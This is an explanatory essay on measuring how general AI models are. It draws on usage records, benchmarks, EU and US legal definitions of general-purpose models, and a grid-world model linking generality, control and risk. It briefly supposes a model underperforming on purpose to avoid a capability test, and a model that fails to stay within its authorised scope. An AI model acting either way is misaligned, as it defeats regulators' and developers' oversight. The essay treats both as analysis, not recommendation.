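People also use language models for a very wide range of activities outside work. Iscenko and colleagues compared conversations with a US survey of how people spend their time, and found conversations related to activities that fill 98% of Americans' waking hours. Dealing with government services and civic duties was almost twenty times as common in the conversations as in people's days. But an activity counts even if the model helps with only a small part of it, such as writing a packing list for a trip.

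### The effective number of uses

Shares can be turned into a measure of breadth. A simple count of uses would treat one that accounts for half of all conversations the same as one that accounts for a thousandth. The effective number of uses corrects for this. If use $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the total, it is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

With four equally common uses, each squared share is 1/16, the sum is 1/4 and $N$ is 4. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so $N$ is about 2.6. Conversations split among these three uses are as concentrated as if there were 2.6 equally common uses.

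If the last row counts as one use, $N$ rose from about 4.0 to 4.6 for the ChatGPT topics in the first table. The increase came mostly from the decline in writing's share, because squaring the shares gives the largest ones the most influence.

Tomlinson's team used perplexity, a related measure that is less sensitive to the largest shares. It is 2 to the power of the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. For shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, it gives 2.8 instead of 2.6. For Bing Copilot, entropy rose by about 0.5 bits in nine months, so the effective number of activities rose by about 40%. The number of user goals needed to account for 75% of activity also rose by 40%, from 20 to 28.

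This growth in breadth probably came from new users. Tomlinson and colleagues cite another analysis of Bing Copilot, covering the same period, which found that individual users' tasks became less varied. The two trends are compatible. If a hundred people each use a model for one purpose, and all the purposes are different, the effective number is 100 for the group and 1 for each person. The group's figure shows that a model has many uses, but not that any one person could rely on it for all of them, which is what human-centred generality requires.

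The result also depends on how finely researchers divide the uses, so $N$ is not a true count of the ways people use ChatGPT. If they split every category in half, $N$ doubles without any change in what people do. Splitting only practical guidance into its four finer categories would raise ChatGPT's $N$ from 4.6 to more than 6. Chatterji and colleagues also classified the same messages by O\*NET's 41 broadest work activities. Seven of these account for 77% of messages, and $N$ is about 9 or 10 if none of the others is more common than the seventh.

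The choice of categories can make the same product look broad or narrow. In Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, Counts and colleagues found 169 of the 332 work activities at more than a minimal level. But when they sorted prompts by intent, looking up information and refining existing text made up almost 60% of the total, so the effective number of intents is below 6. A nurse and a lawyer who both ask for a clearer paragraph have the same intent but are doing different jobs. Effective numbers are therefore comparable only when the categories are the same, and a change over time is more informative than the number itself.

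Even a change within one product can be misleading. According to The Decoder, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai traffic between November 2025 and February 2026, but they had been at 21% in January 2025, so the decrease over the whole period was only two points. Programming was also moving from the chat site to the API, the interface through which other software uses the model. The share of the ten most common tasks there rose from 28% to 33%. Use of the chat site may therefore have become more varied partly because programmers were leaving it.

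### How many occupations the records cover

Google's study found at least 50 users doing tasks from each of 68% of detailed occupations. Those occupations account for 88% of US employment, but this doesn't mean that 88% of workers use AI. The classifier infers an occupation from the conversation, so someone who asks about a strange noise in their car may be matched to mechanics without ever having worked as one.

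Coverage within occupations is much thinner. A task counted as covered if at least 25 users had attempted it.

| Share of an occupation's tasks with enough users | Share of occupations |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| At least a quarter | about 30% |
| At least half | 11% |
| At least three-quarters | 3% |

Among occupations with any covered tasks, the median share of tasks covered was 21%. In the first Economic Index, 36% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks covered, and the figure in later editions is 49%. Iscenko and colleagues point out that the 49% combines several reports. Because it is cumulative, it can rise but not fall, even if people stop using the model for some of the tasks.

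If a task needs a fixed minimum number of users to count as covered, coverage depends on the size of the sample. A task that comes up once in a million interactions would have about 15 users in Google's sample, too few to count. In a sample twice as large, it would have about 29, which would be enough.

Microsoft's studies avoid this by counting an activity as in use only if it makes up at least 0.05% of the total. The threshold also guards against some classification errors. If the classifier assigned 5% of the total at random, each of the 332 activities would get about 0.015% by mistake, well below the threshold. If it assigned 20% at random, each would get about 0.06%, and all of them would seem to be in use. Real classifiers mostly mistake an activity for a similar one, so such an extreme result is unlikely.

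Counts and colleagues report that almost half of consultants' work activities did not appear in consulting firms' Copilot records. This could mean that Copilot can't do those activities, that nobody has tried using it for them, or that people do them with another tool.

### The selection problem

People tend to bring models the tasks that models do well. Suppose there are 100 types of task. Users send 95% of their prompts to 20 of them, where the model succeeds 90% of the time. The other 5% of prompts go to the remaining 80 types, where it succeeds 30% of the time. The success rate per prompt is

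$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.87$$

But averaged over the types of task, it is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.9 + 80 \times 0.3}{100} = 0.42$$

Both figures are correct, because the model satisfies 87% of the requests it gets but is poor at most kinds of task. The first figure is useful to a company checking whether its current customers are well served, and the second to someone who wants to know whether the model is general or who is about to use it for something new.

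The rate per prompt is also a poor guide to progress in generality. If success on the 80 neglected types rose from 30% to 90%, the average over types would rise from 42% to 90%, but the rate per prompt would rise only from 87% to 90%. Raising success on the 20 popular types from 90% to 95% would bring the rate per prompt to almost 92%, but the average over types to only 43%. A developer who trained models to maximise success on logged prompts would therefore have more reason to improve the popular types than the neglected ones.

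Some evidence suggests that users do select tasks in this way. Tomlinson's team had a model estimate how much of the work in each activity Copilot could help with, which they call the activity's scope. The share of an activity's conversations with at least moderate scope had a correlation of 0.64 with the logarithm of how common the activity was. They conclude that users have discovered the informational tasks where AI can help most.

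People don't use models only for tasks the models do well. Requests for images and other media more than tripled their share of ChatGPT use in a year, although they have the lowest ratings of any topic. How often a task comes up and how tedious it is also affect whether people bring it to a model.

Low use is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 users to their activity, and the users reported that AI could do a larger share of their work than the usage records for their occupations suggest. This may be because not everyone in an occupation does all its tasks, or because the survey mostly reached heavy users, who may also overestimate what AI can do. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reported that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, though the scientists surveyed thought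 generating ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results. Claude may be worse at those activities, or researchers may prefer to do them without it.

One remedy is to estimate success separately for each type of task and then give the types weights that don't depend on how often people ask. In the invented example, a sample of 100,000 prompts would contain about 60 for each neglected type, enough to tell a 30% success rate from a 90% one. Tomlinson's team do something similar for occupations. Their score for occupation $i$ is

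$$a_i = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.0005]\; c_j\, s_j\, w_{ij}$$

Here $f_j$ is activity $j$'s share of all conversations, $c_j$ is how often the AI completes the user's task, $s_j$ is how often its scope is at least moderate, and $w_{ij}$ is the activity's importance to the occupation. The first term is 1 if the activity is common enough and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average of one score for users' goals and another for the AI's actions.

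Suppose an occupation has three activities with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The AI completes the first 80% of the time and has enough scope in half the cases, so that activity contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20. It completes the second 90% of the time and has enough scope in 60% of cases, which contributes 0.16. If nobody uses AI for the third, the total is 0.36. Averages for groups of real occupations ranged from 0.03 for forest and conservation workers to 0.38 for media and communication workers.

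This method gives popular tasks no extra weight, but it scores an untried activity the same as a failed one. If the AI could do the third activity as well as the first, the score should be 0.44. People may also select within each type, asking for help only with short or simple cases. Anthropic's January 2026 report also weights the tasks in each job by importance and success, and it has the same problems.

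### How well the conversations go

Researchers have tried to measure success using users' ratings, users' replies and a model's assessment of the conversation. Few users rate an answer, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Tomlinson's team therefore used ratings mainly to check the third method, in which a model classifies whether the AI completed the user's task. Across activities, the two measures correlated at more than 0.75. On both, Copilot did better at writing and explaining than at data analysis and creating images.

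A correlation across activities can be high even if many individual judgements are wrong, because the errors partly average out. When people and the model judged completion in WildChat conversations, the kappa between them was 0.29 in one comparison and 0.12 in another. The kappa between people was only 0.25, so the model was not clearly worse than a second person. Agreement was probably low because a transcript often doesn't show what the user wanted or what happened next, and graders can't recover that information by being more careful.

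For ChatGPT, GPT-5 labelled each exchange good, bad or unknown based on signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. Good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Among exchanges labelled good or bad, the share that were good rose from about 75% to just over 80%. Over the whole period, the ratio of good to bad exchanges was more than 7 for self-expression, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media.

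These figures measure visible reactions. A user who gives up and closes the window leaves no reply to classify, and one who believes a wrong answer may say thank you. Errors are also easier to notice in some tasks than in others. Users complain immediately about code that doesn't run, but poor advice about a career or a symptom may sound fine for months. The ratio for technical help may therefore be low partly because users can detect failures there more easily. The higher ratings for requests for information or advice don't show that those answers were more accurate.

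For its January 2026 report, Anthropic estimated success by asking Claude standard questions about each conversation in a sample from November 2025, including whether the task had succeeded. *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), an unofficial copy of the company's summary, gives a success rate of 66% for tasks that need a college-level education. The rate covers only the tasks people brought to Claude, so the selection problem applies. A model may also overlook the same kinds of mistakes in a transcript that it makes in its own answers.

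The June report classifies outputs instead. It identifies an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations, but this figure doesn't measure success, because a document full of errors still counts as an output.

Anthropic's March 2026 report, based on data from a week in February, compared experienced users with newcomers. According to The Decoder, the experienced users' success rate was about 4 percentage points higher after adjusting for task, model, purpose and country. Practice probably helps, as Schellaert and colleagues would expect. But people who got poor results early are more likely to have stopped using Claude, which would leave a more successful group of long-term users even if nobody had improved. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time, including those who leave, to separate the two effects.

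### Benchmarks built from real prompts

In usage records, different models get different requests, so their success rates aren't comparable. Researchers can solve this by giving every model the same real prompts. WildBench (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) does this with 1,024 tasks selected from WildChat. GPT-4 Turbo grades the answers using a checklist for each task.

Such a benchmark is closer to everyday use than an examination is, but it contains only tasks that people thought of bringing to a chatbot. It is also dated, since people may now ask for things that users in 2023 would not have tried. Microsoft's classification of intents has a similar problem, because Counts and colleagues built it partly from WildChat and then applied it to conversations from 2025 and 2026. WildBench also leaves out prompts that seemed easy, which makes it better at separating strong models but unable to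 show whether a strong model still fails at easy tasks. The difficulty-based measure of generality requires that information.

A model that grades other models may favor longer answers or answers written in its own style. WildBench reduces the length bias by treating a narrow win as a tie when the preferred answer is much longer. Its rankings agree closely with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. This agreement is better evidence that WildBench predicts what people prefer than that it measures accuracy, because people and models could both favor the same confident, polished mistakes, and Zhou and colleagues found that people often accept wrong answers.

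Votes are also limited because they show only which of two answers is better, so a model can win most of its comparisons without being good enough to rely on. If one model gives usable answers to 40% of requests and its rival to 30%, the first will probably rank higher, even though it fails most of the time.

### Agreement and conflict with trials and benchmarks

Writing is the most common use of ChatGPT at work, making up about 40% of work-related messages. It was also among Copilot's more successful activities, which is consistent with trials that found gains in professional writing. Models may succeed at writing partly because users often give them a draft to work from. In about two-thirds of writing messages to ChatGPT, users ask it to change text they supply, and editing makes up almost a quarter of all prompts in Microsoft's workplace assistant. A draft already contains most of what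 a model needs to know, whereas many people in the 2022 experiment left out information GPT-3 needed to write an email.

Longer tasks also succeed less often in these records, as they do in METR's tests. iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding* reports that tasks that would take a person several hours had lower completion rates than shorter ones, and that users did better when they broke long tasks into steps and corrected the output. A success in these records can therefore include a lot of work by the user, whereas the models in METR's tests had to finish the task without help.

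At the level of occupations, the records broadly match earlier predictions. Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between their scores and those from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, whose annotators had estimated which tasks a language model could speed up by at least half. The Copilot data are from 2024, so some details are probably out of date. Data analysis was one of Copilot's weakest activities then, but it was the largest research use of Claude in 2026.

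The clearest conflict is between users' impressions of AI's help and what trials measure. In Anthropic's survey, 86% of users said that AI had made them faster and 69% that it had improved the quality of their work. Developers in METR's first trial also thought AI had made them faster, but they were slower with it. The survey covers newer models and many more kinds of work, so most of its respondents may well be right, but asking them can't replace measuring time and quality. The same is true of health advice. ChatGPT Health often underestimated emergencies in the evaluation cited earlier, and a user who was falsely reassured might rate that conversation highly.

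Benchmarks can also reveal gaps that hardly appear in records of real use. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, but none of the 24 categories of ChatGPT use would show this. People who know that a model will forget yesterday's conversation either paste it in or don't ask for anything that depends on it, so the record contains no failure.

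## How laws decide that a model is general-purpose

Trials and usage records show the degree to which a model is general, but only after people have started using it. A law that places duties on the developers of general-purpose models needs a yes-or-no answer about whether a model is general-purpose, preferably before release. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is one such law.

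### The definition in the AI Act

Under Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. Models used only for research or prototyping before release don't count. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

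The Act doesn't specify how much generality is significant, what makes two tasks distinct or how many tasks make a wide range. Its recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, suggest different criteria. Recital 97 bases the definition on what a model can do. Recital 98 treats size as evidence of generality and says that a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general if it was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts). Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can produce many kinds of content.

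### The Commission's test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a way to check whether a model meets the definition. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication) and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission uses these two conditions because it did not think it feasible to list every capability and task that should count. It emphasizes language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

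For many language models, a developer can estimate the training computation, $C$, from the number of parameters, $P$, and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, $D$:

$$C \approx 6\,P\,D$$

The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP as roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. But the threshold and Recital 98's billion-parameter size rule can give different results. One of the Commission's eight reference models has 3.8 billion parameters, so the size rule would cover it, but it was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters, too few for the size rule, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, above the threshold.

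The draft threshold was ten times lower, at 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that some small models in the draft, which universities and nonprofits had trained for research, were not typical of the models the law should cover.

The criterion is only indicative. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that misses it is general-purpose if it can do a wide range. The guidelines describe nine models that are too narrow. One is a text model trained with 10²² FLOP, and the other eight all used 10²⁴, ten times the threshold. Two of these, for playing games and modelling the weather, don't produce the right kind of output. According to the Commission, the other six meet the criterion but are still too narrow:

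- transcribing speech
- generating speech from text
- increasing the resolution of images
- filling in missing parts of images
- generating music from text prompts
- generating sound effects

The two image tools are puzzling examples because the criterion mentions models that turn text into images, and a tool that sharpens a photograph doesn't need any text. The Commission seems to have applied a looser version of its own rule. These examples show that a model can exceed the threshold tenfold and still do only one thing. They don't show how often the criterion gives the wrong answer, because the Commission chose them to illustrate exceptions.

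The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the document is dated 18 July 2025, so the later date is probably an error rather than the date of a revision. The changes to the Act that took effect in July 2026 mainly concern high-risk uses and a ban on certain sexual images.

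The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. So far, no public decision seems to have depended on whether a particular model was general-purpose. The largest developers have few grounds to dispute the label, so the first such case is more likely to involve a small or specialised model.

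### The case for and against compute

The main argument for using training compute is practical. Developers plan and pay for computing resources in advance, so they can usually tell before training whether a model will cross a threshold. They can also estimate the figure from existing records by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' maximum speed and the share of that speed the chips reached. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. A test of abilities, by contrast, requires a finished model, questions and an agreed pass mark. A developer could also avoid the label by making the model do badly on purpose.

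Mondaq reports that the draft guidelines called compute "currently the best metric for legal certainty". The final version still calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and the Commission says it may consider benchmarks in future.

The objection to using compute is that it measures the scale of training, whatever the training was for. A developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a chess program that only plays chess. The Commission's criterion separates general models from narrow ones mainly through its condition about output. Its compute condition mainly separates larger language models from smaller ones, which is closer to a distinction in capability than in generality.

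The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks it poses to society. Training compute is therefore used as a proxy for generality at one threshold and for capability at another that is a hundred times higher.

Compute also becomes a weaker guide to whether a model is general-purpose as training methods improve, because developers can get the same abilities with less of it. A threshold that fits the models of 2025 may miss general models a few years later. The Commission can lower the threshold, but someone would first have to notice that general models were falling below it.

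### Defining and counting tasks

Before the Act's text was final, several groups tried to define generality in terms of tasks. A 2022 draft from the EU's member states covered any system whose provider intended it for "generally applicable functions" such as recognising images or answering questions. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, warn that this definition might include methods as simple as linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They cite a survey in which 45% of European AI start-ups said their systems met the draft definition and another 13% were unsure.

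Gutierrez and other colleagues had proposed a narrower definition in 2022, in which a general-purpose system can do, or be adapted to do, a range of distinct tasks, including some that the developer did not deliberately train it for. The last condition is useful because it excludes a bundle of a thousand programs that each do one task. Such a bundle might qualify under the Act's final definition, which has no such condition. But the condition is hard to apply to a language model, because the model's training text may contain examples of almost any task. The condition could also make a model look less general if its developer deliberately trained it on everything users commonly ask for.

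Uuk and colleagues compare four ways to turn such definitions into tests.

| Approach | What it examines | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many distinct tasks the system could do | Someone has to write the list and keep it up to date |
| Performance | How well it does them | Benchmarks and pass marks are hard to agree on |
| Adaptability | How easily people can get it to do new tasks | Some general systems don't learn new tasks from a few examples |
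| Emergence | Whether it gains new abilities as developers scale it up | It is hard to predict, and its absence proves little |

AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, is one example that supports judging models by their adaptability. Players found prompts that made it do things unrelated to the game, so the developer had not narrowed the underlying model by using it for a single purpose. A law based on intended purpose would not have covered these other uses.

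Uuk and colleagues suggest that a system should count as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any one of the four approaches, though they also say the approaches work best together. This rule is too generous if a system can qualify on quantity alone because, as they point out, a crude autocomplete program could in theory help to write any report, but very badly. Requiring both quantity and performance would exclude such a program.

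The number of tasks a system can do also depends on what counts as one task. A proposal by Nicolas Moës would require about ten tasks from an official EU list. Ten tasks would be about 5% of the 213 in BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, but only about 0.05% of the 19,500 task statements in the O\*NET database. O\*NET lists recommending economic policies and advising on economic policies as separate tasks, so a system could score twice for much the same ability.

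People can agree on what a system does and still disagree about how general it is. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, imagine a language model that translates posts on a social network. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction". If the use is social media, the model seems very general because it serves everything people do there. By that standard, basic software that encrypts messages or puts data into a standard format would be even more general, because it is involved in more activities. If the use is next-token prediction, the model does only one thing.

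These descriptions are all correct, but they describe different levels, namely the setting, the service and the mechanism. The service is the most useful level for a legal test, because it is what people ask the system for and what a tester can check. Under such a test, encryption software isn't general just because many products contain it. It is still unclear how finely to divide services, since translation between 100 languages could count as one task or thousands. The effective number of uses in conversation records also depends on how finely uses are divided.

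El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider two other ways to count. One is to weight uses by their financial value, which they note could make an investment company's trading software more general than a language model. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly took this approach when they privately defined AGI by the revenue it would generate. The other is to count the functions that a system offers to outside software, but this could rank a payroll program with hundreds of functions above a chat model with a single function that accepts any text. El-Mhamdi and colleagues settle on the number of tasks that outside users can ask for, which is more sensible but again requires deciding what counts as a task.

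### Testing abilities instead of counting tasks

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published an outside study of how to measure generality directly. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, start from 14 cognitive abilities and choose four domains that they consider essential:

- attention and search
- understanding and expressing ideas
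- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

This partly avoids the counting problem. Translating a social media post and translating a contract both require understanding and expression, so they don't count as separate evidence of generality. But someone still has to choose the domains, and the choice can change the answer. The four domains leave out memory, for example, which was one of GPT-5's clearest gaps.

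The method first excludes models that can't accept instructions for a variety of tasks. For each domain, it then uses ADeLe's labelled questions to find the level of demand at which a model succeeds half the time, leaving out questions that demand more of another ability.

The tester can then average the scores or count how many domains reach a pass mark. Burden and colleagues leave the pass mark to regulators but show the effects of different choices. The table gives the average scores for some of the 15 models in their study. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained the small Distill-Qwen models on the output of its much larger R1 model.

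| Model | Average ability | Passes at 3 | Passes at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.85 | No | No |
| Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 3.68 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |

Burden and colleagues suggest that a pass mark of 4 fits people's intuitions about which models are general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o's average of 3.90 is below 4, whichever kind of average they use. A pass mark of 3.75 would include GPT-4o but exclude the largest Llama model. Even a pass mark of 3 would exclude GPT-3.5-Turbo, which people used for many purposes in the early days of ChatGPT.

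The pass mark matters much more than the kind of average. For most of the 15 models, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means differ by less than 0.1. In Fourati's results for GPT-5, by contrast, a zero for memory storage made the average drop sharply. Only the two oldest of the 15 models score near zero in any of the chosen domains, and they are weak in all of them.

The test mostly measures capability because it relies on ADeLe's ability scores. A model with modest but equal scores fails, even if it covers all the easier tasks. Counting the domains in which a model reaches a pass mark is closer to measuring breadth, but with only four domains the measure is very coarse. Neither version uses the steepness of the model's performance curve.

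Burden and colleagues also propose tying the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could do a level 3 task and one in 10,000 a level 4 task. The scores in the table aren't yet calibrated this way. If regulators adopted this calibration and kept a pass mark of 4, they would require far more than ordinary competence. Calibrating the higher levels would be difficult. The team would need to test about 100,000 people to expect one success on a level 5 task, so they suggest extrapolating from easier tasks.

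The study reports that ability rises with training compute, which supports using compute as a proxy, but its compute figures look wrong. The scale on its graph ends at about 10²² FLOP. By the formula $C \approx 6PD$, the 405-billion-parameter Llama model would pass that after only about 4 billion tokens, and even the Commission's small reference models were trained on trillions of tokens. The upward trend may be real, but the graph can't be used to judge whether 10²³ FLOP is a sensible threshold.

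### Frontier laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The last condition is much like the adaptability approach of Uuk and colleagues.

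New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but with a cost condition instead of a definition of generality. The bill covered models above the threshold if the computation had also cost more than $100 million, and models distilled from those if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

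These laws use generality very differently from the AI Act. Their compute threshold is a thousand times the Commission's 10²³, so even a thoroughly general-purpose model can fall outside them. California's three conditions exclude a very large model built for a single purpose, such as predicting the weather, but most cases will depend on compute. Both states wanted to cover the most powerful models, and a measure of capability suits that aim better than a measure of generality.

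### Three models under the tests

A large chat model, a speech-transcription model and a small distilled model show where the tests give different results. Suppose the transcription model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The distilled model has 2 billion parameters, and its developer used 6 × 10²² FLOP to train it from scratch on 5 trillion tokens generated by a model with 100 billion parameters.

| Test | Large chat model | Transcription model | Distilled model |
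|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's criterion | Meets it | Meets it | Misses it |
| Commission's exceptions | Still general-purpose | Too narrow | General-purpose if it does a wide range of tasks |
| Four approaches of Uuk and colleagues | General-purpose | Probably narrow | Depends on testing |
| Method of Burden and colleagues | Depends on the pass mark | Excluded at the first step | Depends on the pass mark |
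| California's SB 53 | Covered above 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Not covered |

In Europe, the chat model is easy to classify as general-purpose, and the transcription model is almost as easy to rule out. The Commission rules it out by looking at the model's tasks and setting aside the compute figure. If a developer added translation, summaries and answers to spoken questions, the model would gradually become general-purpose, but the guidelines don't define the point at which that happens.

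The distilled model is the hardest case because the Commission does not count most of the computation used to make it. At about two operations per parameter for each token, the larger model used about 10²⁴ FLOP to write the training text. The guidelines count such computation towards the 10²⁵ threshold if the text is not public. For the 10²³ threshold, they seem to count only computation that directly updates the new model's parameters. Neither count includes the original training of the larger model. The small model therefore falls 40% short of the 10²³ threshold, although writing its training text alone took ten times that much computation.

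If the distilled model can competently do a wide range of tasks, it is still general-purpose under the Act. But its developer has to recognise this without the criterion, and has an incentive not to check carefully. Such cases will probably matter, because the 7-billion-parameter distilled model that Burden and colleagues tested scored almost as well as a Llama model with 58 times as many parameters. However, the four domains may favour models that DeepSeek distilled specifically for reasoning.

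New York's original bill explicitly addressed distillation, but it would not have covered this model either. Even if the larger model had crossed the 10²⁶ threshold, the computation for the smaller one would probably cost well under the bill's $5 million minimum.

Distillation can take even less compute if a company starts from someone else's small model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute to modify it. One of the reference models has 1.54 billion parameters and took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so a third is about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens from a stronger model would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 600 times less. The Commission justifies the one-third rule as a sign of a significant change in generality, capabilities or risk,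 but a model could change significantly with a tiny fraction of that compute.

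## What generality implies for safety and control

Laws that place special duties on general-purpose models assume that generality has some connection with risk. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) examine that connection by separating generality from capability and from agent control, which is how deliberate and unvarying a system's own behaviour is. This differs from people's control over the system, so a system that nobody could switch off might still have a high degree of agent control.

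They expect capability and generality to increase risk and agent control to reduce it, with some exceptions. An incompetent system is also dangerous if people depend on it, but its failures are familiar. A system more capable than its makers is harder to predict, since anyone who could predict all its solutions would be just as capable.

### A grid with pits

To make the three factors measurable, Burden and Hernández-Orallo define them for a very simple world. An agent starts in one cell of a rectangular grid, moves one cell at a time, and has a fixed number of steps to reach a goal. Some cells are pits, and an agent that enters one can't get out. The difficulty of a layout $\mu$ is the chance that an agent moving at random fails to reach the goal:

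$$h(\mu) = 1 - P(\text{a random walker succeeds in } \mu)$$

The difficulty is 0.1 if the goal is nearby and the random walker reaches it 90% of the time, and 0.98 if the goal is behind a row of pits and the walker reaches it 2% of the time. Capability is the area under an agent's performance curve, as before, and generality measures how steep the curve is.

Difficulty is defined as the walker's failure rate, so the walker's performance curve is a straight line. It succeeds 70% of the time at difficulty 0.3 and 20% at difficulty 0.8. If the layouts cover every difficulty from 0 to 1, its capability is 0.5, half the maximum. The spread formula gives it a normalised generality of 0.67 or 0.82, depending on how one corrects the printed definition. Burden and Hernández-Orallo had expected low capability and medium generality.

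The result looks stranger next to another of their examples, an agent that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid. If half the layouts at each difficulty have the goal there, this agent's success rate is 0.5 at every difficulty. It has the same capability as the walker but a normalised generality of 0. The walker seems more general only because it moves aimlessly in every layout. Any agent would get the same straight line if testers used that agent to define difficulty, so we can't learn anything about the walker from its score.

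Agent control does distinguish the two. For agent $\pi$ in layout $\mu$, it is

$$c(\pi,\mu) = H_{\max} - H(\pi,\mu)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the states the agent visits, a measure of how uncertain an observer is about where the agent will be. On a grid of 64 cells, an agent that is equally likely to be in any cell has the maximum entropy of 6 bits, so its control is 0. One that is equally likely to be in any of four cells has an entropy of 2 bits and a control of 4. One that always follows the same path has an entropy of 0 at every step and a control of 6. (If $H$ instead covers all the cells an agent passes through in an episode, even a fixed path has some entropy, though usually less than wandering.)

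An agent's overall control is its average control over the layouts where it succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a small $\delta$ that the tester chooses. Its risk is the probability that it falls into a pit, averaged over all layouts.

### Whether more control means less risk

Burden and Hernández-Orallo claim that increasing an agent's control will reduce its risk. They reason that lower entropy means fewer moves off the successful path, and so fewer chances to step into a pit. But the argument fails because control and risk are averages over different sets of layouts.

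An agent could reach the goal by one fixed path in half of the layouts and walk straight into a pit in the rest. It would have the maximum control of 6, because only the successful half counts towards control and its path there never varies. Its risk would be 0.5.

The developer then trains the agent until it also succeeds in the other half of the layouts. In those layouts it avoids every pit but takes varied routes, with an entropy of 2 bits. The training makes the agent much safer, cutting its risk from 0.5 to 0, but lowers its average control from 6 to 5.

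The control score counts only layouts where there is little risk to reduce. An agent that falls into a pit can't reach the goal, so if it succeeds at least 95% of the time in a layout, it falls into a pit at most 5% of the time. Most of a dangerous agent's risk comes from the layouts the score leaves out. Including them would not help, because an agent that falls into the same pit every time is perfectly consistent.

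If two agents usually reach the goal in the same layout, the one that wanders less probably runs a smaller risk. But Burden and Hernández-Orallo say that deliberate behaviour helps only when the system's goals fit people's safety standards. Consistency is similarly weak evidence that a language model is safe, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

People's control over a system is a separate matter from how general the system is. If a developer shelved a general-purpose model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, that would not show that generality was the cause. A narrow program with access to the same computers could also exceed its authorised scope.

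### Predictable failures and unforeseen uses

Burden and Hernández-Orallo describe generality as a danger, because a system that is good at many kinds of task takes longer to prove safe, but also as a reassurance, because people can count on the system to do all the easy tasks.

These effects are compatible because the danger comes from breadth, while the reassurance comes from coverage of the easier tasks, which is generality in the difficulty-based sense. A pocket calculator has excellent coverage and almost no breadth. A language model that can do something in every field but fails some easy tasks in each has great breadth and poor coverage, which is a bad combination for anyone who has to decide when to trust it.

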